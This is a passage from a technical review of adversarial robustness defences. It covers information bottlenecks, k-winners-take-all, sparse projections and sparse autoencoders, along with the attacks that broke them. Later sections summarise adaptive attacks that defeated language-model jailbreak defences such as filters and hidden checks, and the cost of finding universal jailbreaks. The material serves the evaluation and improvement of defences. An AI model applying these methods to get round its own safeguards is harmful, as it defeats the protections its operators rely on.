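*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) gave a fuller version of the argument. An image contains many features that help predict its label. Some are robust, such as the shape of an animal, and others are fragile, such as a faint texture that happens to go with one category. An ordinary network uses both. A network limited to the information it needs should weight each feature by its importance for the label. An attacker who relies on a fragile feature would then have to change it much more, perhaps by more than the norm ball allows. Fischer presented this as a hypothesis to test by experiment, not a proven result.

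Limiting the information in a code is not enough by itself to make a classifier robust, because the few bits that remain may depend on fragile features. The final answer of any ten-class classifier is itself a code that holds at most 3.3 bits about the image, yet attackers can flip the answers of ordinary classifiers with tiny changes. The penalty is also an average over ordinary images, so it does not directly limit what the encoder does with an adversarial image, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The argument works only if a network trained under the penalty tends to discard fragile information first. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

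### The conditional entropy bottleneck

VIB also penalizes information about the label, which the network needs. Suppose the code is a single number with noise of variance 1, and the network puts cats near +3 and dogs near −3. The penalty for a code centred on μ is ½μ² nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so it is about 4.5 nats for each image, although the label carries only 0.69 nats of information if cats and dogs are equally common.

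Fischer's alternative, the conditional entropy bottleneck or CEB, charges only for information that the label does not already supply. This is

I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z).

In the form that Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, used for training, the objective is to minimize the average of

−log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · log [ p(z|x) / q(z|y) ].

The symbols x, y, z, p(z|x) and q(y|z) mean the same as in VIB. The new part is q(z|y), a reference distribution that the network learns for each class. Lowering ρ tightens the bottleneck, and a very high ρ turns it off.

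In the example, the reference for cats would be centred on +3 and the one for dogs on −3. A cat with its code at exactly +3 now costs nothing, and cats at 2.5 and 3.5 cost only 0.125 nats each. With noise of fixed variance, as Fischer and Alemi used, the average penalty for an image is

½ · e^(−ρ) · ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²,

where f(x) is the network's code for the image before the noise and μ_y is the centre of its class. Training thus pulls all the images of a class towards one point. At test time the network uses f(x) directly, without noise, which means the attacker faces an ordinary deterministic network and gradient attacks need no averaging over random draws.

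Fischer's experiments on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, are the clearest of these tests because all the networks encoded each image in four numbers and differed only in training objective and bottleneck strength. A strong ℓ2 attack succeeded on 100% of images against the ordinary network, 55.2% against VIB at ρ = 4, and 35.8% against both VIB and CEB at ρ = 0. Having a code of only four numbers gave the ordinary network no protection against this attack, but limiting the information in those numbers made the attack succeed less often.

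At ρ = 0, by Fischer's estimate, the CEB code held just enough information to identify one of ten classes. Tightening the bottleneck further made the network only slightly more robust and much less accurate. Under two other attacks, robustness increased steadily as ρ fell, and CEB did better than VIB at every setting. This dose–response pattern resembles the one Saiyed and colleagues found with sparsity, but here each network was trained from scratch at its own setting, and accuracy did not fall until the bottleneck became very tight.

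### CEB against adversarial training

The boldest claim for CEB was that it could match adversarial training without using adversarial examples. Adversarial training had made the network of Mądry and colleagues, then the usual standard of comparison, more robust on CIFAR-10 but less accurate. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for the same network trained normally.

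Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks of the same architecture, with ρ from −1 to 5. Those with ρ below 1 failed to learn. The others reached 93.9% to 95.1% accuracy on unaltered images, about the same as an ordinary network's 94.4%. Under an ℓ2 attack, many CEB networks kept more than 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for the ordinary network and 45.7% for an adversarially trained one. Several CEB networks also beat the adversarially trained network under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained to resist, which reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 8%.

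These figures would have been remarkable if they had measured true robustness, since the defence barely reduced accuracy and did not depend on the type of attack. One reason for caution is that the ordinary, undefended network did much better than the adversarially trained one under the ℓ2 attack. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training had failed to carry over to a new kind of attack. Their attack, which took only 20 gradient steps, may also have searched poorly against networks trained in the ordinary way.

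Fischer and Alemi had also removed batch normalization, a common component that rescales activations during training. With it, CEB networks of this size rarely kept more than 10% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. A tighter bottleneck still helped, but most of the reported robustness disappeared. Batch normalization has no obvious connection with how much a code retains about an image, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation.

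Network size also mattered. On ImageNet, under a strong targeted attack, CEB raised the accuracy of a 152-layer network from 0.09% to 17.09%. Almost none of the 50-layer networks reached 1%, with or without CEB.

Fischer tried to rule out gradient masking with transfer attacks. He made adversarial images on the network of Mądry and colleagues and on a CEB network with a loose bottleneck, then gave them to a CEB network with ρ = 0. They worked less well than a direct attack. The opposite result would have been a clear sign of masking, but this one is only weak evidence in CEB's favour, because transfer attacks are usually weaker anyway. A direct attack can beat them and still miss most of the adversarial examples.

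Later work along these lines did not settle the matter. Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, wrote that noise-based methods such as VIB were "far less impressive" at resisting attacks than at compressing, and blamed the noise. They measured the information with a second network trained in competition with the first, and found the best robustness at moderate compression, at the bend in the curve relating compression to prediction. This conflicts with the rule that less information is always safer. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, derived a tighter bound than VIB's and reported that it improved robustness. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) directly re-examined the claims about robustness.

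### Keeping only the largest activations

The closest historical relative of a sparse autoencoder is k-Winners-Take-All, or k-WTA, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed as a replacement for the ReLU in image classifiers. For a layer with outputs a₁ to a_N, it computes

φ(a)ⱼ = aⱼ if aⱼ is among the k largest outputs, and 0 otherwise.

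A TopK SAE applies the same rule to its features. Xiao and colleagues applied it throughout the network and usually kept 10% or 20% of each layer's outputs.

The rule makes the network discontinuous, like the toy SAE that kept only its strongest feature. If the rule keeps output i at 0.50 and drops output j at 0.49, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order. The next layer then loses 0.50 times the weights attached to i and gains about 0.50 times those attached to j. These two sets of weights may be completely different, so the jump can be large. A ReLU causes no such jump, because a unit that switches on starts from zero.

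Xiao and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights almost always changes its set of winners when the direction of its input changes by more than a small amount. This amount is smaller for wider layers. An attacker who takes even a short step is therefore likely to cross a jump, after which the gradient from the starting point is of little use for predicting the loss. A lower k also makes each jump larger, because the values at the cutoff are higher.

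Training still works because it changes the weights, not the image. In a wide network, different images activate nearly separate sets of winners, so a small change to the weights switches the winners for only a few images. The loss averaged over the training set therefore changes smoothly.

Xiao and colleagues designed the k-WTA network to make adversarial examples hard to find, "evasive rather than eliminated", because other researchers had found that accurate classifiers always seem to have them. They plotted the attacker's loss at 2,500 points around a test image. The surface was smooth for a ReLU network and extremely jagged for a k-WTA network, and they concluded that the k-WTA network's gradient is hardly any use to an attacker. Saiyed and colleagues also argue that a sparse code reshapes the attacker's optimization, but they deny that their defence works by spoiling gradients, which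 is how Xiao and colleagues intended theirs to work.

Their figures for CIFAR-10 are below. The networks have 18 layers, and the k-WTA versions keep 10% of the outputs. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy under any attack tried, with changes to each pixel value limited to about 8/255. TRADES and free adversarial training are variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | ReLU, unaltered | ReLU, attacked | k-WTA, unaltered | k-WTA, attacked |
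|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Free adversarial | 82.6% | 41.6% | 78.4% | 49.1% |

Sparsity alone gave little protection, since the k-WTA network with ordinary training had only 13.1% robust accuracy. Combining sparsity with adversarial training raised robust accuracy by five to eight percentage points and reduced ordinary accuracy by three to five. The gain with standard adversarial training was larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where robust accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.9%.

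Keeping about 10% of activations instead of 20% made the networks more robust with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but below 10% both ordinary and robust accuracy fell steeply. Saiyed and colleagues saw no such turning point in their language models, where the sparsest code they tried blocked the most plain-model suffixes. However, they measured the share of attacks that succeed, which can keep falling after a model stops working well, whereas robust accuracy drops when a classifier stops working.

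Three gradient attacks gave more widely spread results for k-WTA networks than for ReLU networks in all six comparisons that involved adversarial training, across both datasets. With standard adversarial training, for example, the results ranged from 43.6% to 46.3% for the ReLU network and from 50.7% to 64.4% for the k-WTA network. The k-WTA networks may therefore lack the loss maxima of similar height that Mądry and colleagues found in ordinary classifiers. If so, a better attack could lower the lowest figure in the table further.

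As in the language models, attacks built on a smooth network also often failed against a network with a sparse code. With ordinary training, the sparse code raised accuracy under such an attack from 18.9% to 62.6%. After adversarial training the effect nearly disappeared, with the two networks at 71.0% and 73.4%.

The defence also rested on an argument that applies poorly to SAEs. An attacker can sometimes get around a discontinuous component by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of it. Xiao and colleagues argued that this would fail against k-WTA because the attacker would need an approximation at every layer, and the errors would accumulate. Saiyed and colleagues put an SAE at only one layer, so an attacker would need only one approximation. The mechanism that Xiao and colleagues describe also cannot explain the results on the two LLaMA models, because their ReLU SAEs have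 no discontinuities.

### A guarantee for sparse projections

All the figures so far come from running attacks, and a better attack could lower them. For a simple enough classifier, one can instead calculate how large a change to the input it will withstand. Work from 2025 on sparse principal component analysis does this for a linear classifier and shows one way sparsity can improve robustness without just hiding weaknesses from attacks.

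Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes an image by a few numbers, called components, each a weighted sum of the image's pixels. The weights are chosen to capture as much variation between images as possible. In ordinary PCA, every pixel contributes to every component. Sparse PCA forces most of the weights to zero, so each component depends on only a few pixels. The bottleneck is at the input, before the classifier, rather than at an internal layer. "Sparse" here refers to the weights rather than to the number of active components, and all the components may be active at once. In the terms used for SAEs, both versions of PCA are narrow bottlenecks.

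Let W be the matrix of component weights and let a linear classifier, or "head", have weights u and offset b. The score of an image x is

s(x) = u · (Wx) + b = v · x + b, where v = Wᵀu.

The vector v combines the projection and the head into one weight per pixel. The labels y are +1 and −1, so the classifier classifies x correctly when the margin m(x) = y · s(x) is positive.

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. A change δ alters the score by v · δ. The most harmful choice moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖v‖₁. The classifier therefore stays right as long as ε is smaller than

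ε*(x) = m(x) / ‖v‖₁.

This certified radius is exact, because a change of that size can bring the margin to zero. If the attacker's limit is on the ℓ2 norm of the change instead, the same reasoning gives m(x) / ‖v‖₂, where ‖v‖₂ is the ordinary length of v. In each case the divisor is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker, and a smaller dual norm gives a larger radius for the same margin. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for the correct class against each of the others.

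A two-pixel image, (2.0, 0.5) with label +1 and no offset, is enough to show the effect. A dense classifier with v = (0.8, 0.6) gives it a score of 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9. The absolute weights sum to 1.4, so the certified radius is 1.9 / 1.4 ≈ 1.36. A sparse classifier with v = (1, 0) gives it a score of 2.0, and its absolute weights sum to 1, so the radius is 2.0. The sparse classifier ignores the second pixel, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it.

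But this requires the ignored pixel to be unimportant. For the image (0.5, 2.0), the dense classifier has a score of 1.6 and a radius of about 1.14, while the sparse one has a score and radius of only 0.5. Sparsity reduces the attacker's leverage but may also reduce the margin, so the certificate guarantees an improvement only when the leverage falls proportionally more than the margin.

Both vectors in the example have length 1, so the sparse classifier's divisor is no smaller under the ℓ2 norm. It can be much smaller under the ℓ∞ norm. If a component of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, its absolute weights sum to √784 = 28. If it spreads its weight evenly over only 5% of the pixels, or about 39, they sum to about 6.3. For the same margin, a classifier that relied on the sparse component would have a radius about 4.5 times as large as one that relied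 on the dense component.

The advantage is less certain with many components. A hundred components with 39 pixels each have 3,900 non-zero weights in total, so each pixel contributes to about five components on average, and the combined vector v may have hardly any zeros. Sparse components lower the upper bound on ‖v‖₁, but the actual value depends on how the head combines them.

The 2025 experiments compared ordinary and sparse PCA on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs. Each method reduced the images to between 100 and 200 components, and a small network with two hidden layers then classified them. On MNIST, sparse PCA kept about 5% of the weights in each component. The two methods performed almost equally well on unaltered images. When a one-step gradient attack changed each MNIST pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above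 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Attacks with many steps widened the gap.

The advantage was smaller under the ℓ2 norm, especially on MNIST, as the calculation predicts. It was also small on the aeroplanes and frogs under Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients. The classifier in these experiments was non-linear, so the exact certificate doesn't apply to it. The corresponding bound for a non-linear network multiplies the size of the projection by the network's greatest sensitivity to its input, and is usually very cautious.

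Even so, this is the cleanest support for sparsity from image models. A linear projection has no jumps or hidden gradients, and both versions were equally narrow, so the comparison isolates the sparsity of the weights. But the tasks were very easy by 2025 standards, and the mechanism differs from the one Saiyed and colleagues propose. An SAE's encoder weights are usually dense, and its sparsity comes from having few features active at once.

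A similar guarantee holds for sparse activations, but only if the same features stay active. Suppose a layer keeps its k largest outputs, and the smallest of these exceeds the largest of the others by a gap g. Changing every pixel by at most ε moves an output with pixel weights w by at most ε‖w‖₁. If this bound is below g/2 for every output, the same k outputs stay active and the layer is linear, so the margin calculation applies as before. For example, with a gap of 0.2 and pixel weights whose absolute values sum to 10 for each output, the active set cannot change for any ε below 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

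A certificate needs gaps large enough that no permitted step changes the winners, whereas the defence by Xiao and colleagues works best when the gaps are so small that any step changes them. A sparse code could in principle protect an image in either way, but not in both at once. Suffix attacks on language models aren't confined to a norm ball, so the certificate would be little help against them.

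### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

Several recent studies apply SAEs to vision models, with "robust" in the title or an attack in the experiments. Saiyed and colleagues attacked a network that had to run on an SAE's reconstruction, but none of these studies did so.

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) study accuracy on shifted data. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. Fine-tuning it on one set of photographs usually makes it worse on other kinds of images, such as sketches or artistic renderings of the same objects. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for activating SAE features that were inactive for the same image in the original model, and they removed the SAE afterwards. Accuracy averaged 64.6% over four shifted datasets, against 59.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. A simple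 penalty on any change to the representation reached 64.5%, so the sparse features added almost nothing to accuracy.

One of the four datasets, ImageNet-A, consists of "natural adversarial examples". These are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, not inputs that an attacker searched for. The study is therefore evidence about preserving what a model has learned, not about the attacker's loss landscape.

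Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, used an SAE to detect attacks. They trained part of its code to predict whether named concepts, such as a beard, are present in an image, and measured how uncertain those predictions were. One-step adversarial images usually produced more uncertainty than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a threshold on this measure separated the two with a score of 0.948 for a vision transformer and 0.869 for an 18-layer convolutional network, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ding and colleagues present this as a test of whether their concepts describe the model faithfully, not as a defence. The attacks were not designed to keep the uncertainty low, as adaptive attacks would be.

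They also looked at where in a network the damage occurs, which bears on Saiyed and colleagues' finding that late SAEs protect less. On a dataset of celebrity faces, retraining a single layer on adversarial images helped the transformer most when the layer was early, with gains of 17.6 percentage points at the first layer and 4.3 at the last. In the convolutional network, the last layer tested gave the largest gain. If early layers matter most in transformers, that would fit the language results, but the transformer's layers differed much less on ImageNet.

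The closest thing to an SAE defence is for robots. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. An attacker can disrupt such a model with an adversarial patch, a printed or inserted pattern that covers part of the view. The paper identifies an SAE feature that was active when the patch was visible. When a separate detector detects a patch, the defence subtracts a fraction of that feature's contribution from the model's activations. It leaves the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it isn't a bottleneck.

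The gains were modest. The success rate of the model π0.5 rose from 26.0% to 32.4% over 500 trials when the patch was visible in ten short intervals. With three intervals, it rose only from 46.8% to 49.2%, which could be due to chance. For a smaller model, the gains were 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points, and its success rate without any attack fell from 41.4% to 36.6%. Suppressing the feature constantly, without the detector, reduced π0.5's success rate with three intervals to 9.4%.

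The defence worked best against an unoptimized patch, a plain picture of a robot gripper, where it raised success with ten intervals from 4.4% to 33.6%. Horiba and colleagues had optimized the other patches against the models without the defence, so those results measure only how well it resists an attacker who doesn't know about it. When the optimized patch stayed in view throughout, the defence lowered π0.5's success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%.

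## The view that bottlenecks hide adversarial examples from the attacker

Most of the evidence for bottlenecks so far is that attacks fail more often. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others who specialize in breaking defences think attacks can fail even when the adversarial examples are still there. In their view, a defence that makes the attacker's loss landscape rugged or flat defeats one kind of search, but a better search will find the examples.

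The track record of published defences supports this view. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine image defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences, even though the designers had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks.

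Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can mask gradients. It can introduce discontinuities, add randomness, or use a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Bottlenecks can easily do the first two, since sparse codes can change discontinuously and VIB's codes are noisy. But a defence that could mask gradients may be robust for other reasons, so each defence has to be tested separately.

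### A step that the gradient does not reveal

Suppose the input is a single number x, which starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The attack succeeds if the loss exceeds 1. The loss is

L(x) = 0.3 − 0.1x if x < 0.6
L(x) = 2 if x ≥ 0.6.

Every input from 0.6 to 1 is an adversarial example, and these inputs make up a fifth of the allowed range. But the slope at 0 is −0.1, so a gradient attack moves left, away from them, and ends at −1 with a loss of 0.4. More steps don't help, because the slope is the same everywhere to the left of the jump. A researcher who ran only this attack would conclude that the model is robust at 0.

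An attacker can find the jump with small changes to the search. A random starting point lands beyond it one time in five, so ten restarts succeed with a probability of about 89%. The attacker can also compare losses over a wider distance. The loss is 2 at x = 0.7 and 0.37 at x = −0.7, so the average slope is (2 − 0.37) / 1.4 ≈ 1.2, which correctly points to the right. A third option is to use a second model that does the same task but has a smooth loss. If that loss rises to the right, following it leads to x = 1, which also fools the first model.

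A flat loss landscape causes the same problem. If the loss were 0.3 everywhere to the left of the jump, the gradient there would be zero and the attack would not move.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an attacker can't try every value as they could with a single number. Adversarial examples may also occupy a tiny fraction of the norm ball, in which case blind search is hopeless and losing the gradient is a serious setback for the attacker.

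### Signs of gradient masking

Masking can make an attack do worse than one it should always match or beat. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of this kind, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and others to testing defences, gives a longer checklist. The main signs are as follows.

- Transfer attacks or gradient-free attacks beat gradient attacks on the defended model. An attacker who has the model's weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do. If the gradient attack still does worse, the gradients are probably misleading it.
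- Robust accuracy keeps falling as the attacker adds steps or restarts. A search that has converged gains little from further effort. Gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and few realistic attackers could afford the first number but not the second.
- A very large perturbation budget doesn't bring accuracy down to chance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each by 0.5 can turn every image solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Any accuracy above that level means that the attack is missing adversarial examples.
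- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack. The longer attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* adds that a one-step attack should not do far worse than other attacks, because a large gap suggests that the gradient at the original image points in a useless direction.

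A defence can pass these checks and still depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds learned random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet categories, an adversarially trained network without the noise kept 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and one version with the noise kept 60.4%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 42.6%, about eight percentage points below that of the network without noise.

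Masking can also coexist with real protection. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high accuracy under white-box attacks combined with only fair accuracy under black-box attacks indicates both. The checks are therefore better at exposing a bad evaluation than at showing that a defence works, though researchers still use them for the latter. For example, *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a variant of adversarial training, reports that extra attack steps and restarts barely lowered the method's robust accuracy.

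### k-Winners-Take-All under a better search

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested k-WTA because Xiao and colleagues had designed it to spoil gradients, and a defence that worked this way would have contradicted the 2018 finding that masking gradients does not make a network robust. They attacked the CIFAR-10 networks that Xiao and colleagues had released, changing each pixel value by at most the usual 8/255.

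They began with ordinary PGD, running 400 steps where the original evaluation had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss along a line through a test image, changing the input by at most 0.1%. The loss stayed almost constant over short stretches and jumped between them. Each jump marks a change in which activations win, and the gradient describes only the plateau the image is on.

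They solved this by measuring the slope over a wider area. At each step, they randomly perturbed the current image 20,000 times, each time by about as much as the attack allowed, and estimated the average direction in which the loss rises. Over that many samples, the individual jumps largely cancel out and the overall trend remains. After 100 such steps, robust accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training, down from the reported 13.1%, and 0.16% for the adversarially trained network, down from about 50%.

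The second result is especially damaging because an adversarially trained network with ordinary ReLUs kept 43.6% in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. Adding k-WTA seems to have undone nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, probably because this training needs an attack that reliably finds adversarial examples for the network to learn from. Jagged gradients weaken that attack too, so the network never learns to resist the examples the attack misses.

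The networks were exactly as sparse in the new tests as in the old ones, so keeping 10% of the activations had removed practically none of the adversarial examples at this perturbation size.

Xiao and colleagues also reported that k-WTA resists transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) made the transfer attack adaptive by training the substitute network on labels assigned by the defended network. Under this attack, k-WTA did about as well as no defence, or slightly worse, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST.

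Later work turned averaging into a general method. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, treat a rugged landscape as a form of gradient masking in its own right. Their attack replaces the loss with its average over nearby images,

L̃(x) = average over η of L(x + η),

where η is random noise. Too little noise leaves the landscape rough, and too much brings in images that are no longer informative about x. With only 16 noisy copies per step, 100 steps of smoothed PGD reduced k-WTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 30.7%, compared with 48.2% under ordinary PGD. The drop is smaller than the one Tramèr and colleagues found, perhaps because they used over a thousand times as many samples.

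All six defences in the study lost accuracy under smoothing. One, inspired by VIB, adds noise to the network's second-last layer. Most of its apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 disappeared when ordinary PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10, which cut its accuracy from 39.8% to 13.9%. Smoothing lowered it further to 12.5%.

The k-WTA results also show the limits of gradient-free attacks as a test for masking. ZOO, a gradient-free attack that estimates slopes by comparing losses at neighbouring points, left k-WTA with 70.2% accuracy, much more than ordinary PGD did. By the usual comparison, k-WTA would therefore have appeared not to mask gradients, even though its designers built it to do so. According to Eustratiadis and colleagues, a rough loss surface can distort ZOO's estimates too. A gradient-free attack's failure is good evidence against masking only if the attack can work on rough loss surfaces.

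### Information bottlenecks under restarts and stronger attacks

The information bottlenecks VIB and CEB, unlike k-WTA, were not designed to disturb gradients. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues tested whether the two methods do so anyway. One of the colleagues, Alemi, had helped develop both methods.

On MNIST, the researchers trained ten VIB networks at each bottleneck strength. Under a one-step attack, the best of these did much better than ordinary networks, as Alemi and colleagues had found in 2016. They classified more than 10% of the images correctly even when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. Since there are ten digits, a network that sees identical grey images can classify only about 10% of them correctly, so the attack must have been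 missing adversarial examples. The researchers then ran a 40-step attack with a smaller limit of 0.2, and the VIB networks' robust accuracy fell to zero as the number of random starting points increased.

The CIFAR-10 experiments began with the 20-step attack from earlier work, run once per image. Some of the ordinary, undefended networks scored higher under this attack than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an adversarially trained network. An attack that makes undefended networks look highly robust can't measure how much a defence helps. A weak attack is therefore also the more likely explanation for Fischer and Alemi's similar result.

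They therefore moved to a combination of three stronger attacks, with 5 to 10 restarts each and 100 to 200 steps per restart. Every ordinary network fell to 0% accuracy, and the best CEB network kept 15.8%. That is well below the 45.8% for adversarial training, though the comparison is uneven because the 45.8% was measured against PGD alone.

The loss of the best CEB network was almost flat around a test image of a truck, whereas the loss of an adversarially trained network typically slopes smoothly. Gradient attacks follow the slope of the loss, so an almost flat loss gives them little guidance. CEB pulls all images of a class towards a single point in the code, which might make the classifier so confident that its loss hardly varies nearby.

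Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether information bottlenecks improve robustness over no defence. Some CEB networks clearly beat the undefended ones under the strongest attacks. But networks that differed only in the random seed used for training had very different robust accuracies, and the researchers could not identify the cause. They suggest that some of the variation may come from training difficulties and some from attacks that were still imperfect. If the attacks were imperfect, even 15.8% could be too high.

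They also tested the theory behind these defences on a toy problem with two features. The sign of the first feature always gives the label, and its value can be as large as 10, so reversing the sign usually takes a large change. The second feature never exceeds 1 and has the right sign only 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, the sign of the first feature. Contrary to Fischer's argument, a simple VIB classifier also used the second feature, even though the first was sufficient, and an attacker could exploit this by changing the second feature by 1.

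Some later papers on information bottlenecks used attacks too weak to settle the question. In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) cite the problem of masked gradients and propose an improved VIB. Under 20-step PGD, they report accuracy of 41.8% for VIB and 53.7% for their own method on MNIST, but only 4.0% and 14.1% on Fashion MNIST. Even these figures may be too high, because a 20-step attack had already given misleading results for this family of defences.

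### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues published a similar re-evaluation of twelve defences for language models. Some of these defences add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, filter inputs or outputs, or rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. None inserts a bottleneck. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

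The attacks used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Against one defence with a hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

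Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text generally unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on the text. A gradient attack on a language model may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. PGD's failure against an image classifier is more surprising, because PGD is normally a strong attack there.

The study supports the claim that a low success rate under a generic attack is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. That is a reason to be sceptical of any new language-model defence, including a bottleneck, until someone has tried hard to break it. The study doesn't show that these twelve defences mask gradients, because many of the successful attacks did not use gradients and the original tests had often relied on fixed collections of old prompts.

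### When a higher cost of attack is worth having

Defenders can accept much of this and reply that making attacks harder is useful in itself. The averaged attack on k-WTA needed 20,000 samples at each of 100 steps, or two million per image, whereas the original PGD attack took at most 40 steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that defenders should aim to make attacks require enough resources to deter realistic attackers, and not expect perfect robustness.

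Several recent papers measure robustness in this way. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful attack as

average budget per attempt / attack success rate,

and scores a defence by how many times higher this cost is than for the undefended model. If the budget stays the same and the success rate falls from 55% to 19%, roughly the median change for GCG in the 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, the cost rises by a factor of 2.9. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives less credit to successes that took more steps, since the ordinary success rate counts an attack that works at once the same as one that uses up the whole budget.

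Nasr and colleagues choose instead to ask whether an attacker with ample computing power can break the defence at all. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome that difficulty in a day. They still see practical value in filters that stop unsophisticated attackers.

The defenders' argument is strongest when the attacker has to pay the extra cost for every success, but often one success is enough. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, which works on a large share of the requests in a dangerous domain such as biology. Once someone has paid to find one, others can reuse it for almost nothing. If universal jailbreaks exist for a defended model, tripling the cost of finding one is a weak deterrent.

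The defence also works only if attackers have no easier way around it. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that gradient attacks optimized on a substitute model can transfer to the target with a fraction of the effort of attacking it directly. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can delete the bottleneck and use the model without it, so the extra effort matters only when someone else runs the model. Even a modest increase may then help, because each additional query gives the operator another chance to notice the attack and block the account.

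Finally, any estimate of the computation an attacker needs has to be based on the best attack available. Smoothed PGD used 1,600 samples per image against k-WTA, less than a thousandth of what Tramèr and colleagues had used, and still cut the network's accuracy by more than a third. An estimate from one standard attack with fixed settings can therefore become outdated as soon as someone publishes a more efficient attack.

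## The view that compression creates adversarial weakness

Some researchers think that compression can create adversarial examples as well as hide them, and they describe two mechanisms. First, when features have to share dimensions, a change aimed at one feature also disturbs others, and an attacker can exploit these side effects. Second, when a few directions dominate a layer's weights, the layer greatly amplifies small changes along them. Both arguments are about networks that learn under compression, so they may not apply to an SAE added after training.

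### Features that share dimensions

A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on data with more features than the networks had dimensions. The networks often stored the extra features by using directions that were not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a large network could in principle store far more features than it has dimensions.

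In one of their examples, a network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

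Superposition comes at the price of interference. A network reads feature j by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction vⱼ. If every direction has length 1 and feature i has strength aᵢ, the reading is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum over all the other features i.

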